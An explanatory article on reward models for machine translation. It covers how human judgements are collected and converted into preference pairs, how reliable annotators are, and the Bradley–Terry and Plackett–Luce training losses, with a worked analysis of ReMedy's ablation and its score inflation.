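# Reward models for machine translation learned from human preference rankings: how much data they need and how label quality affects them

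## Translation quality, human judgement and reward models

A reward model for machine translation is a learned function that takes a source text and a translation of it and returns a single score. It is meant to give the higher score to whichever of two translations people prefer. Developers use reward models to choose among candidate translations, select training data and train translation systems. The models learn from human judgements of translations, which cost money, require skilled annotators and often conflict. Both the number and the quality of these judgements therefore limit what a reward model can learn.

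### Why translation quality is hard to score

Most sentences have many acceptable translations, which differ in wording, order and tone, and no list contains them all. These are also a tiny fraction of what a system could produce. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) puts the number of possible outputs at about 10⁹⁴ for a twenty-word sentence and a vocabulary of 50,000 words. A scoring function therefore has to give sensible scores to sentences that no annotator has seen.

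Translations can also fail in different ways, as English–Chinese examples in *Advancing Translation Preference Modeling with RLHF* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) show. One source sentence mentions acetylsalicylic acid, "commonly known as aspirin", but the system's Chinese version mentions only aspirin. The Chinese reads well, so only someone who also reads the English can see that the chemical name is missing. Another output, about running a marathon, uses "as easy as eating cake", a literal translation of "a piece of cake", where Chinese has its own idiom.

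Judging a translation normally requires knowing both the source and target languages. Xu and colleagues point out that this makes annotation more expensive, and that finding enough qualified people may be impractical for low-resource languages (those with little digital text). An annotator who knows only the target language can instead compare the output with a reference translation, a human translation that serves as the standard, but someone bilingual has to write the reference first.

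Even suitable annotators disagree. Nguyen and colleagues examined a collection in which crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared machine translations with references. A translation with an average score of 50 out of 100 could easily get anything from 20 to 80 from an individual worker, though scores varied less near the ends of the scale. Professionals also disagree. In *Hy-MT3*, the Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026) had ten professional annotators score 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100, and the ten scores for a single translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. In their overview *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) attribute part of the disagreement to the task itself, because people weigh several valid translations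 differently depending on context and personal taste.

### Ratings, rankings and agreement

Annotators can record a judgement as a rating or a ranking. A rating is a score for one translation on a fixed scale. A ranking orders two or more translations of the same source by quality but does not record how good each one is. The smallest ranking is a preference pair, which consists of two translations and a label marking the better one.

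An example from *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) shows how the common rating methods differ. The Italian source is *Non parliamo italiano* ("We don't speak Italian"), and the system's translation is "I don't speak Spanish!" In Direct Assessment (DA), the annotator gives the translation a score from 0 to 100, perhaps 25. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the annotator marks the type and severity of each error, and the score is the sum of the penalties, generally −1 for a minor error and −5 for a major one. Marking "Spanish" as major and "I" as minor would give −6. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), the annotator marks the errors and their severity but not their type, and then sets a score from 0 to 100 on a slider. A ranking would only place "We don't speak Italian" above "I don't speak Spanish!", without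 showing how much better it is.

Most public data of this kind comes from the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). *In the Blind* (2026) reports that WMT's 2026 human evaluation contains 102,060 annotation items and 561,481 marked errors across 48 translation systems. Someone building a reward model for a language pair or specialist domain that such evaluations don't cover may have only a few hundred or a few thousand judgements, so each unreliable label has a larger effect.

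Krippendorff's alpha is a common measure of how reliable labels are. It compares the disagreement between annotators with the disagreement that chance alone would give:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators judge the same ten pairs of translations, and each prefers translation A five times and translation B five times. They agree on eight pairs, so the observed disagreement is 0.2. The disagreement expected by chance is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all twenty differ, which is 10/19, or about 0.53. Alpha is then 1 − 0.2/0.53, or 0.62. If the annotators agreed on only six pairs, alpha would be 0.24. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018)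 reports the same value for pairwise judgements of German–English translations.

For ratings, the usual version of alpha squares the gap between two scores, so 60 against 95 counts as a much larger disagreement than 60 against 65. If one annotator consistently scores twenty points lower than another, this lowers alpha even if both would rank the translations in the same order.

A low alpha may come from careless annotators, from annotators who don't know one of the languages, or from pairs of translations that are close in quality. A high alpha does not prove that the labels are right, because two annotators who both favour longer translations will agree and still mislead the reward model.

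### Metrics and reward models

Researchers used automatic metrics to score translations long before they talked about reward models. BLEU, introduced in 2002, counts the words and short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation, and penalises translations that are too short. It needs no human judgements, but it gives low scores to good translations that use different words from the reference. COMET, first published in 2020, is a neural network trained on human judgements. Its 2022 version uses the source, the translation and a reference to predict the score that people would give. COMETKiwi, a related model, does not use a reference.

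Tan and Monz (2025), in *ReMedy*, define a translation metric as a function from a source, a translation and, optionally, a reference to a real number. A reward model also fits this definition, but the two are usually trained differently. COMET learns to reproduce ratings, while many reward models learn from preference pairs through the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one translation to another depends only on the difference between their scores. ReMedy combines the two, since Tan and Monz trained it on preference pairs, tested it as a metric, and then used it to score the translations from which another system learned. When ReMedy replaced xCOMET, a larger relative of COMET, in scoring those translations, the system's BLEU score on one test set rose from 28.6 to 29.8, though its scores on neural metrics changed by less than half a point.

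*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that the two research communities do the same job and barely read each other's work. As a test, Gehrmann ran COMETKiwi on the harder translation items of a reward model benchmark, where the task is to pick the translation that human evaluators rated higher. COMETKiwi has 550 million parameters, a small fraction of the size of the language models it was compared with.

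| Correct choices (%) | German→English | English→German | Chinese→English | English→Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| COMETKiwi (2022) | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

The old metric was the best evaluator of Chinese output and nearly the best of German, but it did clearly worse on English. This supports Gehrmann's complaint that the benchmark's designers should have included a translation metric, but it does not show that metrics are better reward models in general.

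The functions a developer can use often depend on whether a reference translation is available. A test set can come with references, but a system in daily use translates texts that nobody has translated before. Evidence on how much is lost without references has changed quickly. In the 2025 WMT evaluation, Lavie and colleagues found that simple metrics with references outranked large language models at scoring individual segments. In the WMT 2026 results that *Hy-MT3* reproduces, the order was reversed. The best language-model judges, working without references, reached a correlation of about 0.74 with human score differences, against 0.61 for COMET-22. However, according to WMT (2026), that year's references came from edited machine output or synthetic generation, whereas professional translators wrote most of the 2025 references from scratch. This change may have put metrics that rely on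 references at a disadvantage.

Once a developer has used a scoring function to improve a system, the function's score is no longer independent evidence that the system is good. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that had used metrics to pick their output, and said that the human ranking would replace it.

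### Three uses of a reward model

Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, tried all three main uses in one set of experiments, with COMET and its reference-free version COMET-QE as reward models.

The simplest use of a reward model is to rank candidate translations. The system produces, say, 100 translations of a sentence, the reward model scores each, and the user sees the one with the highest score. A reference-based metric can also rank candidates if each one is used in turn as the reference for all the others. The system then chooses the candidate that the others resemble most. This procedure, called minimum Bayes risk decoding, needs about 10,000 comparisons for 100 candidates, while scoring them with a reward model takes 100 evaluations.

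A reward model can also select training data, which is useful because large collections of translated sentences contain many poor or mismatched pairs. Ramos and colleagues scored 4.5 million English–German pairs with COMET-QE and got the best results from keeping the top 500,000. For English–French, they kept 300,000 out of more than 40 million. Training on the selected pairs raised BLEU from 35.0 to 35.5 on one task and from 31.5 to 35.6 on the other, while training on random subsets lowered it slightly on both.

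The most ambitious use is in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward instead of by example. The system translates a sentence, the reward model scores the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring translations more likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times, so a learned reward is needed because people could not supply that many scores. With COMET-QE as the reward, reinforcement learning lowered BLEU on one task from 35.0 to 34.2 when it used unfiltered data, and raised it from 35.5 to 36.0 when it used the selected data. Both changes are small and were measured only with automatic metrics.

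Newer algorithms depend even more on the order of the scores. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the system produces several translations of one source. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each translation's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Only translations above the average become more likely. If the reward model gives every candidate the same top score, the system learns nothing from that group, and if it scores a bad translation above a good one, training favours the bad translation over the good one.

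### From simulated feedback to large language models

*Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) traces pairwise ranking objectives in machine translation back to 2011. By 2016 researchers were training neural systems with BLEU as the reward. In 2017 Nguyen and colleagues simulated human feedback by distorting BLEU scores to resemble people's ratings. They rounded the scores to a few grades, added noise that matched the Mechanical Turk data, and skewed them as a harsh or lenient rater would. Their system still improved. Results with real feedback in 2018 were mixed. One system failed to learn from 148,000 star ratings by users of an e-commerce site, but Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler improved a system with careful ratings of just 800 translations. From 2020, learned metrics such as COMET and BLEURT provided ready-made rewards, already trained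 on years of WMT judgements.

Reward models built on large language models came next. In 2024, Xu and colleagues trained one on pairs of human and machine translations, assuming that the human translation was better. *Remedy-R* (2025) describes a language model that scores two translations and is rewarded when its ranking matches the human ranking. The GRRM model of Yang and colleagues scores a group of candidate translations together, whereas a reward model, as usually defined, scores each translation separately. On Chinese–English sentences full of idioms and slang, GRRM picked the expert translation over a machine one 74% of the time, compared with 59% for a Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size. Both models were trained on rankings by another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rather than by human annotators.

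## How annotators' judgements become training pairs

Some annotators choose between two translations, some rank five, and some score translations one at a time without knowing that anyone will later compare the scores. Developers convert all these judgements into preference pairs, and their rules for ties, small differences and contradictions determine what the model learns from.

### Choosing between two translations

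In the simplest format, annotators see a source text and two translations and choose the better translation. FBK's *IWSLT 2011* (2011) describes an evaluation of this kind for a workshop on spoken-language translation. Crowd workers on Mechanical Turk considered content and fluency together, and could declare a tie if the translations were equally good or equally bad. The organisers compared every system with every other.

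*Translationese-index* (2025) used a forced choice, with no tie option, to collect judgements of translationese, the unnatural phrasing that a source language leaves in a translation. Three native Chinese speakers, all master's students in English or translation, picked the translation in each pair that showed more of it. The majority vote became the label, and with three voters and two options there was always a majority. Agreement was very high, with a Fleiss's kappa (which corrects for chance much as alpha does) of 0.84. But the annotators were looking for a single property, in translations from two different generation strategies. Judgements of overall quality rarely reach this level of agreement, because two competent translations can differ in many ways at once.

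A tie can also mean either that both translations are good or that both are bad. Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011), in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*, asked six people to compare the output of two English–Czech systems on 63 sentences, with "both fine" and "both wrong" as separate answers. Of the 378 answers, 25 were "both fine" and 110 were "both wrong", which a single tie option would have merged. All six people gave the same answer for only 24% of the sentences.

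Some formats also record the strength of a preference. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) gave annotators five options: either translation could be better or much better, or the two could be about the same. The worse translation got one penalty point, or two if it was much worse, and the researchers averaged the penalties from three annotators. Averaging can give a different label from a majority vote. If one annotator finds translation A much better than B, and two others find B better, both translations have an average penalty of 2/3 and tie, whereas a majority vote would favour B.

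Whatever the format, it helps to record which annotator made each judgement, because this can't be recovered from the training pairs alone. The public judgement files for WMT's *Shared Task* (2009) list the task, the type of judgement, the sentence number and an anonymous annotator number. With that number, a developer can check whether one person's answers are unusual, and can avoid comparing a harsh annotator's score for one translation with a lenient annotator's score for another.

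### Five-way rankings

For years WMT asked annotators to rank five translations at a time. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, date the switch to rankings to 2008, when the organisers dropped separate 1–5 scores for meaning and fluency. Those scores took a lot of time, and annotators agreed on them less than on rankings. In 2016 WMT collected both rankings and Direct Assessment scores, and scores from 0 to 100 have since replaced rankings.

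In the ranking task, the annotator saw a source sentence and five candidate translations, and gave each candidate a rank from 1 to 5, with ties allowed. Lopez (2012), in *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order*, reproduces one answer from the 2010 German–English evaluation, with the ranks 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4. Comparing each candidate with each of the others gives 5 × 4 ÷ 2 = 10 pairs, of which nine have a winner and one is a tie.

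These ten pairs are not independent judgements. The annotator submitted all five ranks at once, so Bojar and colleagues treat the whole ranking as the unit of annotation. Many of the pairs also follow from the others. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats E, the other six results are already fixed. Without ties, five translations have 5! = 120 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most log₂ 120, or about 6.9, bits of information. Ten independent choices would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible outcomes and could carry 10 bits.

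Mistakes multiply in the same way. An annotator who misreads the worst translation and puts it first creates four wrong pairs, which training treats as four separate pieces of evidence. Large counts of pairs can therefore be misleading: the 13,538 English–Czech comparisons from WMT 2010 came from only 1,395 rankings. Lopez adds that even the rankings were not fully independent, because each annotator ranked translations of three consecutive sentences at a time and the organisers repeated some rankings on purpose to measure agreement. A developer who splits such data at random may put some of a ranking's pairs in the training set and others in the test set. The model is then tested on translations that were also in its training data, so its measured accuracy may be too high.

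One of the five candidates could be a human reference translation, which the organisers included to catch careless annotators. According to Bojar and colleagues, the reference won or tied about 96% of its comparisons in 2010. Including these easy pairs inflated chance-corrected agreement between annotators from 0.44 to 0.49. Such pairs mostly teach a reward model to tell human translations from machine translations, which is less useful than telling a good machine translation from a poor one.

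Individual rankings could be very unreliable. For example, two systems produced the same Czech translation of "It's not completely ideal." One annotator placed the two copies second and fifth in one ranking, and fifth and fourth in another. By 2016 WMT was merging identical outputs, which prevents this error but doesn't make annotators more consistent.

WMT collected these rankings to compare whole systems. For example, Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme adapted TrueSkill, an algorithm for estimating the skill of online game players, to combine the sentence-level pairs into a ranking of systems. A reward model learns from the individual pairs, so its training data includes the errors that average out in a system ranking.

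### Ties and cycles

Ties made up 16.8% of the comparisons in the 2010 WMT data, and how they are counted can change which system looks better. Bojar and colleagues compare two English–Czech systems, CU-Bojar and PC-Trans. CU-Bojar won or tied 65.6% of its comparisons, against 62.1% for PC-Trans, but PC-Trans had more outright wins, 49.4% against 45.0%. Bojar and colleagues recommend leaving ties out, which makes the two systems almost level, with CU-Bojar winning 56.7% of its decided comparisons and PC-Trans 56.6%.

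A preference pair needs a winner, so developers must either drop ties or train on them in another way. Dropping them is simple, but it removes examples of differences that people consider unimportant. The model then gets less training in giving similar scores to equally good translations.

Combining several people's judgements can also produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, even though no single ranking can contain one. If three annotators order the same translations A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can match all three majorities, because A would have to score higher than itself. A model that gives equal weight to the three pairs does best by scoring all three translations the same.

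Lopez pooled all the judgements in each of 25 WMT evaluations from 2010 and 2011, then looked for cycles between systems. Only nine had no cycles, and eight of those compared at most eight systems. In the 2010 French–English evaluation, even the best possible ordering of the systems contradicted 61 judgements. However, a system can be better on some sentences and worse on others, so these cycles do not show how often people's preferences among translations of a single sentence form a cycle.

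### Turning ratings into pairs

Most recent WMT data consists of ratings, which developers can turn into preferences by subtracting one score from another. To train ReMedy, Tan and Monz compared the raw human scores of translations of the same source and kept only the pairs whose scores were far enough apart. For DA they set the threshold at 25 points because they considered translations with closer scores to be equivalent in quality. WMT has used the same cutoff in its evaluation of metrics.

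Five translations that score 82, 78, 55, 50 and 20 illustrate the effect, and the table gives the difference in score for each pair.

| Higher score | vs 78 | vs 55 | vs 50 | vs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 4 (dropped) | 27 | 32 | 62 |
| 78 | | 23 (dropped) | 28 | 58 |
| 55 | | | 5 (dropped) | 35 |
| 50 | | | | 30 |

Seven of the ten pairs remain, and four of these involve the worst translation. The cutoff removes the comparison of the two best translations, although a developer choosing among a strong system's outputs needs to tell good candidates apart. It also treats a score of 78 as equal to both 82 and 55, yet still ranks 82 above 55.

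Small differences in DA scores are worth ignoring because annotators do not always give the same translation the same score. Knowles and Lo studied sets of up to 100 segments that every WMT annotator for a language pair had scored in 2022. When the same translation came up twice, the median difference between the two scores was 5 points or less for most annotators, but as high as 29 for some. These figures are rough because each annotator had at most a handful of repeated segments. A 25-point threshold removes most of the smaller variation but not all of the larger variation.

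The annotators also used the scale in very different ways. One gave every segment a score between 83 and 87, so that person's ratings would yield no pairs under a 25-point threshold. Another put nearly all scores close to 100, 67 or 33, so any two translations in different groups would form a pair. The design of the slider matters too. In 2022 its marks were about 17 points apart, so an annotator who kept to them had to place two translations at least two marks apart to pass the threshold. In earlier years the marks were 25 points apart, and a difference of one mark could be enough.

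Differences between annotators cause a further problem if two translations have scores from different people. A gap of 27 points may then show only that one person is stricter. A common remedy is to convert each score x to a z-score:

z = (x − the annotator's mean score) ÷ the annotator's standard deviation

Converting each annotator's raw scores to z-scores corrects for strict and lenient annotators, but it keeps the shape of each person's score distribution, so scores from someone who uses three values are still not comparable with scores from someone who uses forty. It also works badly on small batches. Knowles and Lo point out that a batch of unusually poor translations lowers the mean, so the same raw score gets a higher z-score there than elsewhere. When WMT calculated the means batch by batch, the correlation between an annotator's raw scores and z-scores could fall to 0.76.

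For MQM data, Tan and Monz used a threshold of just 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 25. The threshold is this low mainly because of how the scores arise. A DA score is an overall impression and can easily shift by a few points, whereas an MQM score is a sum of penalties and changes only if the annotator marks different errors. In the scheme that Song and colleagues used, the penalty for a minor punctuation error is 0.1 instead of the usual 1, and the penalty for a completely failed translation is 25. The threshold therefore equals the smallest penalty for a single error, and Tan and Monz argue that even differences this small can affect quality. The shorter scale explains little of the low threshold, since a quarter of that scale would be 6.25 points, more than the 5-point penalty for a major error.

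A low threshold makes sense only if annotators mark errors consistently. If an annotator notices a misplaced comma in one translation but overlooks a similar one in another, the resulting pair has a clear preference even though the translations are equally good.

### Comparing formats with the same annotators

Song and colleagues tested how much the format matters by having the same people judge the same translations in three ways. In ordinary (pointwise) MQM, the annotators marked errors in one translation at a time. In side-by-side MQM, they marked errors in two translations of the same source together. In side-by-side ranking, they gave only the graded choice with five options, without marking errors.

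The researchers used news text from WMT 2023, with 377 Chinese–English segments and 104 English–German ones, each one or more sentences long. For each language pair, they selected five pairs of systems with similar quality scores on an automatic metric, which made the comparisons difficult. Eight professional translators worked on Chinese–English and ten on English–German. Three of them judged each segment, and the same three judged it in every format. Alpha measures how much they agreed on whether the first translation was better, the second was better or the two tied.

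| | Pointwise MQM | Side-by-side MQM | Side-by-side ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, Chinese–English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Alpha, English–German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| Ties, English–German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |

Side-by-side MQM had the highest agreement for both language pairs, with a clear gain for English–German. Plain ranking was barely more reliable than pointwise MQM, by 0.020 for Chinese–English and 0.005 for English–German, but Song and colleagues estimate that it costs about a third less than MQM, so the same budget buys roughly 50% more judgements. Agreement was low in every format, even among professionals, partly because the systems were so similar.

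Pointwise MQM has so few ties partly because annotators mark the same error inconsistently. When two translations shared wording that contained an error, annotators who saw them separately marked the error in both only 27% of the time for Chinese–English and 45% for English–German. When annotators saw the translations side by side, the figures rose to 68% and 79%. Pointwise MQM therefore gives different scores to equally flawed translations, and a threshold of 0.1 lets many of these false differences into the training data. ReMedy still performed well, but Tan and Monz do not report results for a higher threshold.

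The format also changed many of the labels. Pointwise MQM and plain ranking gave the same result, counting ties, for only 57% of the Chinese–English pairs and 54% of the English–German pairs. Side-by-side MQM agreed with plain ranking on about 63% of pairs in both translation directions. A reward model can therefore be trained on quite different labels even when the same annotators judge the same translations.

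Song and colleagues excluded one Chinese–English annotator whose error count in side-by-side MQM was more than two standard deviations above the average. They removed every segment this person had judged, which left 220 of the 377, and the Chinese–English figures in the table come from this smaller set. Losing 42% of the segments because of one person would be a serious setback for a project with only a few hundred judgements, and the exclusion may not be necessary. Someone who marks too many errors in every translation can still put the translations in the right order, and the consistency of error marking hardly changed when the researchers put this annotator back in.

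Agreement also varied with segment length. In side-by-side ranking of Chinese–English, alpha was 0.297 for the shortest third of segments, which averaged about 13 words, 0.179 for the middle third and 0.208 for the longest. For English–German it fell steadily, from 0.314 to 0.233 to 0.165. Side-by-side MQM also had its highest agreement on the shortest segments, but pointwise MQM showed no clear pattern. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing two long passages overloads annotators, who have to weigh the accuracy and style of both at once. Each group contained only 34 to 74 segments, so the exact values are uncertain, but Bojar and colleagues found a similar pattern in the older WMT rankings. Agreement there was reasonable only for sentences of up to about ten words, while the median sentence had twenty. They recommended showing fewer translations at a time or splitting long sentences.

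The annotators made the pointwise MQM judgements in 2023 and the side-by-side judgements in 2024, so they may have improved with practice in between. That would make the side-by-side formats look better than they are, and the advantage of plain ranking is small enough that practice could account for all of it.

### Order and neighbours on the screen

A newer format combines side-by-side viewing with ratings. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) showed professional translators up to four Japanese translations of the same English text. The translators marked the errors in each one and scored it from 0 to 100 in steps of five. Showing three translations at a time worked best, cutting the time per segment from 77.8 seconds to 53.7 and the average difference between two annotators' scores for the same translation from 20 points to 17.

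Showing translations together can introduce errors. If one system's output always appeared on the left, and annotators tended to favour the left, the reward model would learn to prefer that system's style. Shuffling the positions prevents this, though any preference for the left would still add random errors. Zouhar and colleagues shuffled the translations and found very little difference between the scores at each position. A stronger translation on the same screen had a small effect, lowering the score of a weaker one by about half a point on average.

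Half a point hardly matters on a scale of 100, but it could matter more in a forced choice between two nearly equal translations, where even a slight preference decides the label. Earlier screens can also affect later judgements. Knowles and Lo found that annotators scored a repeated sentence slightly lower after seeing deliberately damaged translations of the sentences around it.

Ratings from a shared screen may also need a lower threshold. When annotators saw three translations on one screen, the scores of two of them differed by 12.9 points on average, compared with 22.2 when they saw each translation alone. A 25-point threshold would therefore discard many pairs in which the annotator had compared the two translations directly and found one better.

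## How a model learns a score from pairs

A preference pair shows which of two translations is better, but a reward model has to score one translation at a time. In training, the model scores each translation separately, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that the preferred translation gets a higher score.

### The scoring layer

Most reward models start from a multilingual language model, which has already learned from large amounts of text in many languages. It turns text into vectors, lists of numbers that represent each word in its context, and its final layer uses these vectors to predict words. For ReMedy, Tan and Monz removed that final layer and added a linear layer that turns one vector, h, into one number:

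r = w · h + b

Here w is a list of weights, b is a constant and r is the score, or reward. The vector h has to represent the whole input. In XLM-R, each vector can depend on the words before and after it, so ReMedy uses the vector of a special marker at the start of the text. In Google's Gemma 2, each vector depends only on the text up to that point, so ReMedy uses the last vector.

The model takes the source, the translation and a reference as input, and the same model works if the reference is left blank. On the MQM part of the WMT 2022 metrics test, the largest version of ReMedy, with 9 billion parameters, had an average accuracy of 75.1% with references and 73.6% without.

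In the XLM-R version, the scoring layer has about a thousand parameters and the rest of the model has roughly 500 million. Training on preference pairs adjusts both parts, but the model has already learned most of what it knows about the languages from earlier training on text, so it mainly has to learn from the pairs which differences between translations matter.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

The training algorithm needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's scores fit the labels. The Bradley–Terry model first turns two scores into a probability:

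P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) ÷ (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^(r_A) shows that only the difference between the scores matters:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The sigmoid function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the two scores are equal.

*A Preference-driven Paradigm for Enhanced Translation with Large Language Models* (Zhu, Trenous and colleagues, 2024) explains where this formula comes from. Suppose an annotator perceives each translation's quality as its true score plus a random error, and picks the translation that seems better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the probability of picking A is the sigmoid of the difference in true scores. The derivation assumes that the errors have the same spread for every pair. This is doubtful for translation, since Song and colleagues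 found that annotators comparing translations side by side agreed more on short segments than on longer ones.

The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotators' choice:

loss = −ln σ(r_preferred − r_other)

Suppose the preferred translation scores 1.2 and the other scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, the probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the annotators had chosen the other translation, the probability would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17.

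The slope of the loss determines how training changes the scores. Here, raising the preferred score by a small amount lowers the loss by 0.31 times that amount, and so does lowering the other score. This 0.31 is also the probability the model gave to the wrong answer, so pairs it already orders correctly and confidently have little effect on training. If training could change the two scores directly, one step with a step size of 1 would move them to 1.51 and 0.09, which would raise the probability of the right answer to 0.81 and lower the loss to 0.22.

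In practice, training changes the model's weights in much smaller steps. Changing the weights also changes the scores of other translations, including ones no annotator has judged.

Some versions of the loss subtract a margin, m, from the difference:

loss = −ln σ(r_preferred − r_other − m)

With a margin of 0.5, the difference of 0.8 counts as only 0.3. The loss rises to 0.55 and the slope to 0.43, so training moves the two scores apart more strongly. A developer can use the same margin for every pair or a larger margin for pairs where annotators found a larger difference in quality.

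### Ranked lists and split votes

The Plackett–Luce model extends the formula to ranked lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best translation, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For three translations:

P(A, then B, then C) = e^(r_A) ÷ (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B) + e^(r_C)) × e^(r_B) ÷ (e^(r_B) + e^(r_C))

If three translations have scores of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3, the probability of ranking them in that order is 0.60 × 0.67 = 0.40, and the loss is 0.92. With only two translations, the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry.

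The Plackett–Luce loss treats a five-way ranking as four successive choices of the best remaining translation instead of ten separate pairs, which changes the effect of mistakes. Suppose a model correctly scores five translations 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and the annotator's ranking has one translation out of place. If the worst translation is first, the loss is 5.6, because only the first choice is wrong. If the best translation is last, the loss is 10.7, because the annotator passed over it in all four choices. Splitting the ranking into pairs gives a loss of 11.7 in both cases. The Plackett–Luce formula doesn't allow ties, so a developer using the old WMT rankings would have to break or drop them.

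When several annotators judge the same pair, a majority vote gives a 2–1 split the same label as a unanimous choice. A soft label instead keeps the share of annotators, q, who preferred translation A:

loss = −q ln σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − q) ln σ(r_B − r_A)

If two of three annotators prefer A, q is 2/3, and the loss is lowest when the model also gives A a probability of 2/3, which requires a score difference of ln 2, or 0.69. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference of 0.8 is slightly too large, so training moves the scores closer together, whereas a majority label would move them further apart. For a tie, q is 1/2 and the loss is lowest when the scores are equal. With soft labels, developers can therefore train on ties, which they often drop.

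Three votes give only a rough estimate of q. A 3–0 vote sets q to 1, and the loss then keeps falling as the scores move further apart, without limit. One remedy is to add an imaginary vote for each translation, which changes q to 4/5, so the loss is lowest when the scores differ by ln 4, or about 1.39. A soft label also doesn't show why annotators disagreed.

### ReMedy's loss and its ablation

Tan and Monz train ReMedy on pairs made from WMT ratings. The loss has a margin equal to the difference between the two human ratings, and a penalty for extreme scores:

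total loss = Bradley–Terry loss with margin + 0.1 × penalty

The loss includes a regularisation penalty, which is zero for scores between −3 and 3. Outside that range, the penalty is the square of the distance to the nearer limit, so a score of 5 has a penalty of 4. The range covers most of the sigmoid's rise, from 0.05 at −3 to 0.95 at 3.

After training, a calibration step divides each score by a number called the temperature and takes the sigmoid, which puts the scores on a scale from 0 to 1. For each language pair, Tan and Monz choose the temperature that spreads the scores most evenly over 20 equal intervals. Their English–German scores for 2022 were mostly between 4 and 6, outside the intended range despite the penalty. A temperature of 1.8 turns scores of 4.09 and 5.00 into 0.907 and 0.941, instead of the 0.984 and 0.993 that the sigmoid alone would give. Because the temperature depends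 on the translations in the test, a calibrated score of 0.9 can mean different things for different language pairs.

An ablation measures what each part of a method contributes by adding or removing one part at a time. The table shows the results of an ablation of the 2-billion-parameter ReMedy on the WMT 2022 MQM test. System accuracy is the share of pairs of translation systems that ReMedy orders as the human scores do. Segment accuracy is the same measure for pairs of translations of the same source, except that ReMedy must also recognise ties. The last two columns describe the scores themselves.

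| | System accuracy | Segment accuracy | Average | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry loss alone | 79.6% | 52.2% | 65.9% | 17.18 | 5.37 |
| With regularisation | 90.9% | 54.9% | 72.9% | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| With margin as well | 89.8% | 55.2% | 72.5% | 1.93 | 0.63 |
| With calibration as well | 90.5% | 55.9% | 73.2% | 0.82 | 0.08 |

Regularisation accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and most of that improvement is at the system level. The other changes are small. The test has only 274 pairs of systems. Adding the margin reduced the number ranked correctly by three, and calibration then raised it by two. Tan and Monz don't report how much the results vary between training runs, so these small differences may be due to chance.

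Calibration can change system accuracy even though it never changes the order of two individual translations. Suppose one system's two translations score 0 and 5, and another system's both score 2. The first system has the higher average, 2.5 against 2. A sigmoid with a temperature of 1 changes the averages to 0.75 and 0.88, so the second system ranks higher.

### Why the scores grew

When ReMedy was trained with the Bradley–Terry loss alone, its average score rose to 17.18, a problem that Tan and Monz call reward explosion. The loss depends only on differences between scores, as they say, so their claim that the model learns to lower it by raising every score can't be right. For example, adding 10 to scores of 1.2 and 0.4 leaves the difference at 0.8 and the loss at 0.37.

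The slopes lead to the same conclusion. In the earlier example, training raised one score and lowered the other by the same amount, so their average stayed at 0.8. The constant b in the scoring layer is added to every score, and training doesn't change it because the two translations' effects on it cancel out.

But the loss falls when the differences between scores grow. Doubling the scores to 2.4 and 0.8 lowers the loss from 0.37 to 0.18. As long as the model orders most pairs correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by stretching the scale. The ablation figures fit this explanation. Multiplying the regularised scores by 12 would give a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 6, close to the unregularised model's 17.18 and 5.37. Most of the rise in the average could therefore come from a wider spread.

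Training can also shift the overall level of the scores as a side effect. It increases the weight of features that are more common in preferred translations. If most translations have these features to some extent, their scores all rise, and nothing in the loss brings them back down.

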